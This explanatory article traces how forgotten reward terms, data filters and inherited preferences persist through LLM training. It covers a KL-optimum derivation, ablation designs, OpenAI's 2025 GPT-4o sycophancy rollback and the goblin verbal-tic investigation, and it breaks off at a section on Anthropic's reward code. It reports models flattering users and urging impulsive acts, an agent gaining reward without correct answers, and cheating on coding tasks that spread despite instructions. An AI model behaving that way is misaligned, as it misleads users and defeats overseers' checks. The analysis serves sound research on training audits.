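# Tracing forgotten reward terms, data filters and default preferences in AI models

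## How a model's objectives build up over the stages of training

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Developers train it in stages, each starting from the model that the previous stage produced. Different teams often run different stages, and a good part of the training material now comes from earlier models. The whole sequence, from collecting data to writing the instructions the finished product runs under, is the model's pipeline.

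A model's tendencies depend on choices made throughout this pipeline. Some of these choices are reward terms, the scores that developers add together to grade a model's output while it learns by trial and error. Others are data filters, the rules or classifiers that determine which text enters a training set. A model also has default preferences, the tendencies it shows where later training has not changed them, and it can have these without anyone having chosen them. A forgotten component is a reward term, data filter or default preference that still shapes a model, although the people now responsible for the model do not know that it does.

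### What can enter at each stage

Pretraining comes first and gives a model most of its knowledge. The developer collects a very large body of text and trains the model to predict the next token in it. The resulting base model does not yet answer questions. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, gives the example of a base model that continues the question "What is the capital of France?" with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because quiz questions tend to come in lists. Much of the data filtering happens at this stage, since someone has to decide what to leave out of trillions of tokens. The model's default preferences also begin here, because the base model learns to produce whatever is likely in its training text.

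Few developers publish full details of pretraining. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence did so in *K2-Horizon* (2026), which documents a family of six models together with their data, code and intermediate versions. The largest model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens in pretraining and about 1.9 trillion more in mid-training, which continues training on more carefully selected text that already includes records of software agents at work. About 10 trillion of the family's pretraining tokens were machine-written, and such text can pass on the habits of the model that wrote it from the start of training.

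Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model to imitate example responses, so that it answers prompts rather than just continuing the text. Whoever wrote the examples influences how the model responds, and the writer is often another model. Developers usually generate more examples than they keep, so this stage involves filtering too.

Preference tuning uses preference data, which consists of pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one marked as better. A developer can use the pairs to train a reward model, which then scores new responses, or can train the language model on the pairs directly. Either way, training rewards whatever the people who marked the pairs favoured, whether or not the developer intended it. A reward model also starts out as a language model, and Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that it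 keeps some of the values of its base model.

Reward terms are introduced during reinforcement learning. The model produces rollouts, which may be single answers or long series of actions, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Scores may come from a reward model, from users, or from a program that checks whether code runs or a calculation is correct. A rollout's total score is usually the sum of several such scores.

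The system prompt comes last. It is text that the operator places before every conversation, and it changes the model's behavior without changing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. An instruction to avoid some habit is therefore a quick fix, but it also hides the habit, which remains in the weights. The next team to use the model without that instruction will see the habit again.

Real pipelines do not strictly follow this order. For its largest model, the *K2-Horizon* team used reinforcement learning to train five experts (for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while knowing when to abstain), merged their weights into one model, and then ran a final round of SFT. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes SFT, then reinforcement learning, then twelve specialists, and a final stage that combines their skills in a single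 model. According to *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), leading developers increasingly work this way. In its own industrial test with six specialists, the combined model recovered 97.0% of the specialists' average gain. That figure measures the intended gains, not how many of the specialists' unintended habits the combined model also picks up.

### Three ways to lose track of a component

Sometimes nobody recorded the component. An engineer sets a threshold in a cleaning script, or adds a batch of examples without noting which model wrote them, and later moves to another team. In other cases, the company that trained the model has a record, but those who build on the model don't. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report*, for instance, excludes the data composition of the first two post-training stages from its scope. The developer may have complete records of that data, but a firm that fine-tunes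 the released model does not have them.

In other cases developers have a record of a training choice but don't know its effect. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak et al., 2025) compares two popular public SFT datasets, both intended to teach models to follow instructions in general. WildChat consists of real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, while Alpaca was written by a model. On political and moral topics, 72.3% of the sampled WildChat responses were neutral, while 67% of the Alpaca responses were supportive. Models picked up these tendencies quickly. After training on WildChat, a small Llama model's probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38. When the same model was trained on Alpaca instead, that probability hardly rose, and its probability of giving a supportive answer rose by 0.15. A developer could have logged the dataset's name, version and date without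 knowing that it would change the model's answers about immigration.

A component can also persist after developers remove it at the source, either in the weights or, less obviously, in data that the old model wrote. *ACLArena* (2026) describes how Microsoft built MAI-Thinking-1 partly by fine-tuning on lightly filtered outputs of several specialist models. If a reward had given one of those specialists a verbal habit, its outputs could pass the habit on even after developers deleted the reward. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports a similar case, in which the company removed a reward for metaphors about goblins when its next model was already in training.

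These cases call for different work. When there is no record, only tests on the finished model or its data can help. When there is a record but the effect is unknown, someone has to run an experiment. When the source is already gone, finding it in the files explains the behaviour but does not fix it.

### Why early pressures last

One might expect later training to wash out earlier training. Often it does not, and a short piece of mathematics explains why.

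In reinforcement learning, developers commonly reward good responses while penalising the model for moving away from what it was before. Take one prompt. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the earlier model gives response y, let π(y) be the new model's probability, and let r(y) be the reward. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: the average, over the new model's responses, of the logarithm of π(y)/π₀(y). With a penalty of strength b, training tries to maximise

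Σ π(y) r(y) − b Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

under the condition that the probabilities π(y) sum to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the solution in a few lines. Add a multiplier λ for the condition, differentiate with respect to π(y), and set the result to zero:

r(y) − b ( log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) + 1 ) + λ = 0

Since b and λ are the same for every response, this rearranges to log π(y) = log π₀(y) + r(y)/b + a constant. Taking exponentials gives the ideal new model:

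π(y) = π₀(y) · exp( r(y)/b ) / Z

Here Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The result is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the same form to the Boltzmann distribution in statistical physics and to control theory, and remarks that research on fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it.

The old model does not disappear from the formula. It stands there as a factor, and the reward only tilts it. Now let the result of one stage be the starting point of the next, with rewards r₁, r₂ and so on, and penalties b₁, b₂ and so on. The factors multiply, so the logarithms add:

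log πₙ(y) = log π₀(y) + r₁(y)/b₁ + r₂(y)/b₂ + … + rₙ(y)/bₙ − a constant

Each stage of training adds a term to the model's overall objective. These terms don't weaken over time, and one disappears only if a later term happens to cancel it.

Suppose 1% of a model's responses to some prompt contain a stock phrase, and one stage of training, with b = 0.25, gives these responses a bonus of 0.5, by intention or by accident. Their weight grows by a factor of e^(0.5/0.25) = e², about 7.39, from 0.01 to 0.0739. The other responses keep their weight of 0.99, so the new total is 1.0639 and the phrase's share is about 6.9%. Suppose a later stage rewards only correct answers, and responses with the phrase are correct exactly as often as those without it. That stage multiplies both groups by the same factor, which normalisation cancels, so the share stays at 6.9%. The phrase persists because the later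 rewards don't depend on it, and an engineer who inspected those rewards would find no mention of it.

A later stage would need a penalty of 0.5 at the same b, or 1.0 if b were twice as large, to bring the share back to 1%. If the developer trains each new generation from the previous one and the forgotten bonus remains in the recipe, the odds are multiplied by 7.39 each round, and the share reaches about 36% after the second round and 80% after the third.

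Data filters enter the same sum through log π₀. A filter that makes a kind of response a hundred times rarer in the base model lowers its log-odds by about 4.6. To restore it, a later reward would have to supply 4.6 × b, or 1.15 in the example, which is more than twice the bonus that made the phrase common. If the filter makes the response so rare that it never appears in the rollouts, training never rewards it. Verma makes the general point that reinforcement learning can reshape the attempts a model already makes but cannot reinforce one it never makes.

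The formula can also be used in reverse, to infer a reward from two models. Christian and colleagues (who write β for 1/b) note that, under mild conditions, the difference between two models' log-probabilities can be treated as an implicit reward, meaning the reward that would have turned one model into the other. An investigator who has two successive versions of a model can therefore estimate what the training between them in effect rewarded, without documentation of that training. The estimate captures only the net effect, so it shows no trace of two terms that cancelled each other.

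### How far the formula holds

The derivation describes an ideal optimum, and real training stops short of it. Many recipes also omit the explicit penalty, but this matters less than one might expect. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, rewarding only success and adding no penalty for moving away from the original model. The model still stayed close to its starting point and kept most of its earlier abilities. They attribute this to reinforcement learning sampling from the model's own responses, which reweights what is already likely instead of pulling the model towards unfamiliar responses.

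The ideal result of SFT, by contrast, is the distribution of its examples, wherever the model began. Shenfeld and colleagues found that SFT could move a model far from its starting point and erase older skills. Across their language-model runs, the KL distance on the new task accounted for about 71% of the variation in forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but it reports a weaker link between distance and forgetting, with a correlation of 0.52 and some cases in which a larger distance did not mean more forgetting. Early pressures don't always survive, because a large round of SFT can overwrite them on the kinds of prompt its examples cover. This argument doesn't apply to other kinds of prompt, where the old default may well remain.

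The experiments of Bhatia and colleagues come close to directly testing the case in the worked example where a later stage rewards neither stance over the other. After SFT, they ran preference tuning on two standard public datasets. The stances set by SFT mostly persisted, because the better and worse responses in a pair usually differed in style or length and took much the same position. On climate change, however, one of the three algorithms moved the share of supportive answers by 0.27. The researchers then built 9,453 prompts with pairs of responses that took opposite sides. With this data, DPO strongly amplified the preferred stance where SFT had already made it common, but got only part of the way where SFT had made it rare. PPO, which has an explicit KL penalty, barely moved the model, and weakening the penalty allowed larger shifts. These results roughly match what the formula predicts.

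Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* compares two production Gemini models with versions that received only pretraining and SFT. The two kinds of model behaved very similarly on tests of refusals, cheating and misaligned choices, which indicates that most of these properties come from pretraining and SFT combined. The comparison does not identify which examples were responsible, and Google DeepMind declines to extend the finding to other families of models.

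A second limit is that the formula treats every prompt separately. Real models use the same weights in all conversations, so a reward meant for one setting can change behaviour elsewhere, as the goblin reward did. The formula gives no way to predict this spread.

The derivation also assumes that the reward is exact and that its terms simply add up. In practice, the training algorithm processes the sum before using it. A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, has the model write several responses to one prompt, adds up the rewards for each, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) give an example in *GDPO* with two responses and two pass-or-fail rewards. If the totals are 0 and 1, the responses receive signals of −0.71 and +0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, they receive the same signals, although the better response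 has now satisfied both rewards. *CorrGRPO* (2026) reports that correlated rewards with large scales can also dominate the standard deviation and suppress the signal from smaller rewards. Liu and colleagues also observed that when one objective is much easier than the others, the model often prioritizes it regardless of the weights developers assign. The influence of a reward term therefore depends on the other terms used with it.

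### GPT-4o's April 2025 update

An update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, is a well-documented case of mixed rewards going wrong in a product. OpenAI describes it in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The rollout began on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

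OpenAI usually developed many small adjustments to the training process, tested each one independently, and then combined them into one model. This update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback, which sometimes favours agreeable answers, probably amplified the shift.

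A hypothetical example shows how a small added signal can have a large effect. The primary reward scores a frank answer one point above a flattering one, and b = 0.25, so training divides the odds of flattery by e⁴, or about 55. The developers then give a fifth of the total weight to a new signal that happens to score the flattering answer one point higher. Diluting the primary reward reduces the margin for frankness from 1 to 0.8, and the new signal's opposing score reduces it further to 0.6. Training now divides the odds of flattery by e^2.4, or about 11. The odds of flattery relative to frankness are about five times as high as before, although the definition of the primary reward hasn't changed.

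The update as a whole almost certainly caused the behaviour, since the trouble arrived with it and the company restored the earlier, more balanced version. The evidence for the thumbs signal's role is weaker. OpenAI called this explanation an early assessment a week after the rollout, and gave neither the weights nor results from a run without the signal. Memory may also have contributed, as the company had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect.

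In the terms used above, the thumbs signal was a component on record with an unknown effect. OpenAI knew it had added the signal but not what it would do in that mixture, and its checks were poorly suited to finding out. Offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in a live comparison seemed to like it, but users' approval is weak evidence of quality when the fault is eagerness to please. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway, and later called that the wrong decision.

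### Finding interactions by ablation

The standard way to learn what a component caused is ablation, which means retraining without it and comparing the results. OpenAI's separate tests instead added one change at a time to the old recipe. Every change can pass such a test while their combined effect goes unnoticed, even when the rewards add up exactly as in the formula. For example, two changes, A and B, might each add a bonus of 0.5 for the stock phrase discussed earlier, at b = 0.25.

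| Changes in the training run | Share of responses with the phrase |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1.0% |
| A only | 6.9% |
| B only | 6.9% |
| A and B | 36% |

Each test finds a rise of about six percentage points, which reviewers might well accept. Adding the two rises would suggest a combined share of 13%, but the true figure is nearly three times that, because the bonuses multiply the odds and a share rises fastest in the middle of its range. Real pipelines also have interactions in a stricter sense, where one change alters how much another counts. Normalising a sum of rewards can cause this. Memory might too, because it would give a model that has learned to agree more views to agree with.

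A leave-one-out ablation starts from the full combination and removes one change at a time. In the table, removing either A or B lowers the share from 36% to 6.9%, a drop that is easy to notice. For the three changes that OpenAI named, the method needs four training runs, one with all three changes and three that each leave one out. But this method can also miss causes. If either of two changes is enough to produce a behaviour, the behaviour persists when only one is removed, so neither appears to be responsible.

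A factorial ablation covers this case by training every combination of changes. Two changes need four runs, three need eight, and ten need 1,024. That many runs would be too expensive with a large model, but statisticians have long used balanced fractions of the full set, which need far fewer runs but give less information about the more complicated interactions. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, ran a small but full factorial experiment. They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan. They then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as a tendency to choose differently when the same options are worded differently. They repeated every combination with three random seeds, and the repeats were needed because some biases changed a good deal when only the seed changed. The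 resulting models resembled each other by base model much more than by dataset. On a standard measure of how cleanly groups separate, grouping by base model scored 0.104 and grouping by dataset scored 0.028. Testing one model with one dataset could not have separated the two influences. The experiment used only two base models, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute, and a much reduced version of Flan, though a looser comparison of Llama and Mistral models gave similar results.

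Verma's account of training a small search agent shows what tracing the effects of reward terms is like on an ordinary budget. The reward added a score for correct answers to several scores for good conduct, such as grounding answers in sources and not wasting searches. At one point the training score was 0.50, but accuracy on separate test questions had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%, because the agent could earn points for conduct without answering correctly. Dropping all the conduct terms did not help, as training on correctness alone collapsed. Rewarding conduct only in proportion to correctness did work, so the fault lay in how the terms were combined. Verma then tried removing the conduct terms one by one, but one run exhausted its memory at about step 618, another paused at about step 250, and a third was still queued. Verma commendably reports these runs as unfinished, and there must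 be many other incomplete experiments of this kind that nobody reports.

Removing training data to test whether it causes a behavior can give misleading results, even when every run finishes. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* examined why Gemini models sometimes express doubt that the year is really 2026. The researchers trained a Gemini base model on 10,000 prompts with answers written by a later Gemini model, and the habit appeared. Dropping the 734 prompts whose answers mentioned a date had almost no effect, but keeping those prompts and replacing their answers with ones from a different family of models removed the habit. The remaining Gemini answers were apparently enough to produce the habit when the dated examples were absent, but not when other examples contradicted it. A test that only deleted data would have missed that changing those 734 answers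 could remove the habit.

All of these designs work only if someone measures the behaviour in question. OpenAI's launch process had no specific test for sycophancy in April 2025, so eight carefully balanced training runs, put through the same evaluations, might all have scored well without revealing any sycophancy.

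## OpenAI's goblins: one personality's reward that spread to other models

OpenAI had no test for goblins either. Users and employees noticed, by reading the answers, that from GPT-5.1 onwards its models put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors more and more often. Although a single "little goblin" does no harm, OpenAI investigated the habit and traced it to a reward term it had designed for one optional personality. OpenAI's account, *Where the goblins came from*, explains in some detail how the company found the cause.

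### From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to look into its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the investigators to check those too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI gives no absolute rates, so both words may still have been rare. The company did not find the figures especially alarming at the time.

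Mentions of the creatures rose much more with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found them concentrated among users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of several personalities that ChatGPT offered. The system prompt for Nerdy instructed the model to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and to undercut pretension with playful language. OpenAI had also trained its models to adopt the personality, using a reward signal meant to encourage its style.

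OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026. It also removed the reward from training and filtered examples with creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone knew the cause. Employees who tried it in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, noticed the goblins immediately. Codex gives the model a developer prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the user's request, and OpenAI added a line there telling the model to leave goblins out. OpenAI published its explanation on 29 April 2026.

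OpenAI had always known about the Nerdy reward, but not that it favoured creature metaphors. By the time the company found out, the habit had appeared in a model that never offered the Nerdy personality.

### The investigation

The first clue came from ordinary traffic. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but for 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Dividing each group's share of the mentions by its share of the responses gives a fair comparison:

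Nerdy: 66.7 / 2.5 = 26.7

All other responses: 33.3 / 97.5 = 0.342

Ratio: 26.7 / 0.342 ≈ 78

On average, then, Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did. OpenAI reasonably argued that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly. But the ratio alone doesn't show that training caused the difference, because the Nerdy prompt asks for whimsy and people who pick that personality may well talk more about fantasy games.

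Goblin mentions in GPT-5.4's traffic dropped when OpenAI retired Nerdy. By the same arithmetic, if Nerdy users moved to other personalities and got goblin mentions at the usual rate there, mentions per response would fall by about 66% without any change in the model's weights.

Changes between model versions are better evidence of a training effect, because the prompt and the audience can't explain a change if both stayed the same. OpenAI's chart shows that from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, mentions rose by 3,881% under the Nerdy personality, to about 40 times the earlier level. They rose by 737% under Quirky and 265% under Friendly, and fell under Efficient and Professional. OpenAI suspected that its training for following personality instructions was amplifying the habit.

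To test this, OpenAI used Codex to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs from the same task that contained neither, and looked at how each reward signal had scored them. If the tasks had differed, a reward could have appeared to favour goblins only because requests for fantasy stories invite goblins and also tend to earn high scores. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality stood out immediately. It gave higher scores to the outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

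If the reward had nothing to do with creatures, about half of the datasets would show a positive difference by chance. OpenAI does not give the number of datasets, but the smallest number that can produce 76.2% is 21, with 16 of them positive. Assuming the datasets are independent, 16 or more out of 21 would be positive by chance about 1.3% of the time, and the same percentage would be even less likely with more datasets. This calculation somewhat overstates the strength of the evidence, because OpenAI singled out this signal after looking at others. A larger limitation is that the 76.2% figure measures how often the difference was positive, not how large it was. OpenAI describes the rewards for creature metaphors as particularly high, but it does not say how much a creature metaphor raised the score.

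Nor does the comparison establish whether the reward responded to the word itself or to something that tended to come with it, such as a joking tone. One could check by replacing "goblin" with a duller word and scoring the same output again. For explaining the habit this hardly matters, because reinforcement learning makes the whole of a high-scoring response more likely, including the parts that earned nothing. It matters more for the repair. A reward for whimsy in general could easily settle on a new mascot once the goblins had gone, and OpenAI did in fact find other tic words, including raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs turned out to be legitimate.)

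This explained why goblins became common under Nerdy, but not why they appeared elsewhere. OpenAI tracked mentions during training in samples with and without the Nerdy prompt. As mentions rose with the prompt, they rose by nearly the same relative proportion without it. For example, if goblins start out in 4% of Nerdy samples and 0.05% of the others, and both rates triple, they reach 12% and 0.15%. The model's tendency to mention goblins has tripled everywhere, but most mentions still appear under Nerdy, so a quick look at the traffic would suggest that the problem was confined to that personality.

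This finding is hard to reconcile with the chart by personality, where mentions grew fortyfold under Nerdy, less than fourfold under Friendly, and not at all under Efficient. The finding comes from samples taken during training, while the chart compares live traffic from two releases that also differed in their other training and their users. OpenAI does not discuss the discrepancy. Judging by the chart, the habit seems to have spread mostly to personalities with a similar tone. If so, an average over all samples without the Nerdy prompt would hide a lot of variation.

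### Why the reward did not stay with its prompt

In the ideal formula for reinforcement learning, this spread should not happen. OpenAI applied the reward only with the Nerdy prompt. Writing N for that prompt and D for any other, the formula gives

π(y | N) = π₀(y | N) · exp( r(y)/b ) / Z

π(y | D) = π₀(y | D)

Goblins become more likely under Nerdy and stay exactly as likely everywhere else.

A toy model with two adjustable numbers, s and t, shows how training under one prompt can change behavior under other prompts that share the same weights. The log-odds of a goblin appearing are s in an ordinary conversation and s + t under the Nerdy prompt. Training under Nerdy raises the sum s + t, and since the sum depends equally on both numbers, each training step raises both by the same amount. To raise the log-odds under Nerdy by 2, training adds 1 to s and 1 to t. The odds of a goblin then rise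 by a factor of e², about 7.4, under Nerdy and by a factor of e, about 2.7, in ordinary conversations, even though the reward never scored an ordinary conversation. A KL penalty does not prevent this if the developer computes it only on conversations with the Nerdy prompt. In this model, the nearly equal growth that OpenAI saw with and without the Nerdy prompt would mean that almost all of the change had gone into s.

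Reused data opens another route. OpenAI describes a feedback loop with five steps:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded examples contain a distinctive verbal tic.
3. The tic appears more often in the model's rollouts.
4. Developers use some of these rollouts for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model becomes still more likely to produce the tic.

The fourth step matters most because it turns a reward into data. Suppose goblins appear in 8% of responses under Nerdy and in 0.1% of ordinary ones. The developers build fine-tuning data for ordinary conversations from 95% ordinary responses and 5% old Nerdy rollouts stored without their system prompt. Goblins then appear in 0.05 × 8% + 0.95 × 0.1%, or about 0.5%, of the examples. A model that imitates this data well will mention goblins about five times as often in ordinary conversation as its predecessor did.

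If the developers now delete the reward but keep the old rollouts, the share of responses containing goblins still rises in the next round. The ordinary responses come from the new model and contain goblins 0.5% of the time, so the share becomes 0.05 × 8% + 0.95 × 0.5%, or about 0.9%.

OpenAI does not say how much of its fine-tuning data came from Nerdy rollouts, or whether those rollouts kept their system prompts. It searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also notes that rollouts can end up in preference data, where they could influence a reward model and, in turn, the later models trained with it.

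Removing the reward and filtering the data, as OpenAI did, is therefore a sensible combination, but a filter on words may not be enough. Google DeepMind found deletion nearly useless against Gemini's doubts about the date, and a model can also pass on traits through data that shows no sign of them. The filter is also a new component in the pipeline. A crude filter on "raccoon" and "pigeon" would remove good writing about wildlife, and a later team might not know why its model had so little to say about urban birds. OpenAI's attention to the frogs suggests that it took some care over this, but it does not describe the filter.

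### An outside experiment with goblins

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied why some trained habits appear only under the system prompt they were learned with while others spread to other prompts. They had a small Qwen model answer user prompts from a public dataset, giving it the first line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt and an instruction to always include a goblin. They then fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on the answers. Each run used a single system prompt, and they tested the resulting model under many others.

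How far the goblins spread depended heavily on the training prompt. After training with "You are a helpful assistant", the Qwen model mentioned goblins in 56.0% of its answers under that prompt and 39.4% under other prompts. Goblins spread much less after training with the Nerdy line, when the rate was 61.9 percentage points higher under that prompt than under the others. Zhao and colleagues propose that a model has a default persona that influences its behaviour under every prompt. They suggest that the effects of training spread more widely when the training prompt evokes a persona close to this default. They measured this distance from the model's internal activations before any fine-tuning. Across 15 training prompts and four behaviours, greater distance correlated with narrower spread, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

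They also looked for the difference inside the fine-tuned models by replacing activations at chosen positions with those from the model before fine-tuning. In models where the goblin habit had stayed local, it depended mainly on the system prompt positions. In models where it had spread, it depended more on the few tokens that introduce the assistant's turn, which are the same in every conversation. These two sets of positions correspond roughly to t and s, respectively, in the toy model.

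The same experiments offer a possible reason why the effect of a reward tied to the Nerdy prompt spread beyond that prompt, which the evidence so far might not lead us to expect. The researchers trained some models on goblins twice, first with no system prompt and then with a specific one, and compared them with models that had only one of the two stages. The table shows how often the models mentioned goblins, averaged over three choices of the specific prompt.

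| Goblin training | Under the specific prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Specific prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| No system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| No system prompt, then specific prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

By itself, training under a specific prompt barely changed the model's behaviour under other prompts. After the model had learned the habit without a system prompt, the same training raised the habit's rate under other prompts from 46.4% to 68.0%. Earlier training on a different behaviour also tended to broaden the spread, though less consistently. If reused rollouts had already led OpenAI's models to mention goblins occasionally by default, the effect of a later reward under the Nerdy personality could have spread much further than in a fresh model.

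The resemblance to OpenAI's case is limited. Zhao and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on examples that all contained a goblin, whereas OpenAI's models learned from a reward that only favoured goblins, in much larger training runs with many kinds of prompt. The study's only reinforcement learning experiment was about cheating on programming tasks, and the cheating spread freely beyond the training prompt. A Qwen model trained under a programmer's prompt cheated in 49.8% of its answers under that prompt, and in 53.6% under a prompt that told it not to.

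The study also tests a way to contain such habits by adding a penalty for changing the model's responses when there is no system prompt. This enforces the separation that the ideal formula assumes. In the Qwen model trained as a helpful assistant, the penalty cut the goblin rate under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly. In the reinforcement learning experiment, it reduced cheating to at most 0.2% under every prompt, including the training prompt, and kept most of the gain in accuracy. Removing a habit even under the training prompt is ideal when the habit is cheating, but a developer who wanted a personality to keep its playful style might find that the penalty removed some of that too.

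### How strong the case against the Nerdy reward is

There is good evidence that the personality's reward promoted goblins under that personality's prompt. Mentions clustered under that prompt and increased between versions, and a comparison that held the task fixed found that the reward tended to favor outputs mentioning goblins. But a reward can only amplify what already appears in the rollouts, so something else must have produced the first goblins. OpenAI concedes that the habit may have started before GPT-5.1.

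It is less certain that the habit spread from Nerdy to other prompts. It grew in parallel with and without the Nerdy prompt, which could be because it spread from Nerdy or because some other reward or batch of data favoured goblins everywhere. OpenAI says the evidence "suggests" transfer, which seems about right.

Retraining without the Nerdy reward, with everything else unchanged, would separate these explanations, and OpenAI reports no such run. A fuller design would also vary the reused rollouts:

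| | Rollouts reused in fine-tuning | Rollouts left out |
|---|---|---|
| Nerdy reward on | the actual recipe | leakage through shared weights |
| Nerdy reward off | leftovers from earlier models | any other cause |

Training a large commercial model in full four times would cost too much just to explain its mentions of goblins. Short runs from an intermediate version would cost far less, and could at least show whether goblin mentions outside the Nerdy personality stop rising when the reward is removed.

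The cause is least certain for GPT-5.5. In OpenAI's chart, GPT-5.5's goblin rate is higher than GPT-5.4's even though users could not select Nerdy, so the Nerdy prompt was not needed. But in its published account, OpenAI does not say whether GPT-5.5 still trained with the Nerdy reward, for how long, or whether the filter was applied to any of its data. The creature words in its fine-tuning data are consistent with the loop, but OpenAI reports only "many" and gives no comparison with earlier datasets, so it is unclear how much they contributed. The reward, the old rollouts and the weights inherited from earlier models are all plausible sources, and they may well have acted together.

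Outsiders had little chance of working this out from the finished model. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post written just before OpenAI published its explanation, reports about an hour of tests on successive GPT models, most of them with ten answers per question. GPT-5.5 said "giraffe" all ten times when asked for a creature beginning with G, and it did not mention goblins when invited to chat about fantasy and adventure. The post took these results as evidence against an artefact of training on human feedback, and leaned towards explaining the goblins as a weak state that coding personas sometimes bring out.

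The tests were reasonable but unsuited to the habit, which was to mention goblins in metaphors about other things. Ten answers were also too few, because if 1% of answers contain a goblin, a sample of ten will contain none about 90% of the time. LM Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, had better data. It counted words in its own traffic, where GPT-5.5 ran without any instruction about creatures, and confirmed the rise.

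### The instruction in Codex

The public learned about the patch from the Codex prompt that OpenAI had posted on GitHub, where Gizmodo found it. The patch was an instruction to GPT-5.5 never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or any other creature unless this was "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". The ban appeared again further down the prompt.

The habit was still in the weights. OpenAI made this easy to see by publishing a short command that starts Codex with the lines about goblins deleted.

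Such an instruction may also fail to suppress a strongly trained habit. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a model to accept harmful requests, then gave it a system prompt telling it to refuse them. It still accepted 26.2% of them, down from 100%, while the original model accepted none. This habit was far stronger than the habit of mentioning goblins, but the result shows that a model can keep a strong tendency even when a prompt mostly suppresses it.

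A prompt patch also makes later data harder to interpret. Codex sessions recorded under the ban will contain few goblins, so someone who searches them for the habit may find nothing. If developers then reuse these sessions as fine-tuning examples without the ban in the prompt, the same loop could instead teach the next model to avoid mentioning creatures. That accident would be helpful here, but it would also be another influence on the model that nobody had documented.

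The way to check for a hidden habit is to run the model without its usual system prompt and count how often the habit appears. Parts of the prompt other than the goblin ban can also affect the model's answers. In *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, GPT-5.5 called goblins "bad" in all ten runs with no system prompt and "good" in all ten with the full Codex prompt.

### Later models

OpenAI's account covers models only up to GPT-5.5, so it cannot show whether removing the reward and filtering the data worked. Fewer goblins in the next model trained from the start without that reward or data would be useful evidence that they did, though other changes to training could also contribute to the drop.

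It is unclear whether later models kept the habit. The alignment chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on obeying restrictions, deceptive interactions with users and misaligned behaviour in realistic work, but none on verbal habits. The omission is a defensible choice of priorities.

OpenAI says the investigation gave its researchers new tools for auditing behaviour. In September 2026 the company also introduced a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour soon after observing it, even when it has not fully explained or fixed it, as Pearl (2026) reported in *‘Be Transparent Only If Asked’*. About five months passed between the first goblin count and the published explanation, and GPT-5.5 began training in the meantime. An early public report might have brought in outside evidence such as LM Arena's sooner, but only if OpenAI had considered a 175% rise in mentions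 of goblins worth reporting.

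## Anthropic's reward code: an unintended input in three models

OpenAI knew about its Nerdy reward but misjudged what it would encourage. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, the reward code received an input it should not have. Claude models can write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought (CoT), before they answer. Anthropic's practice was to reward only what a model did and answered, but in April 2026 it disclosed that an error had let the reasoning affect the score in three models.

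### What Anthropic disclosed

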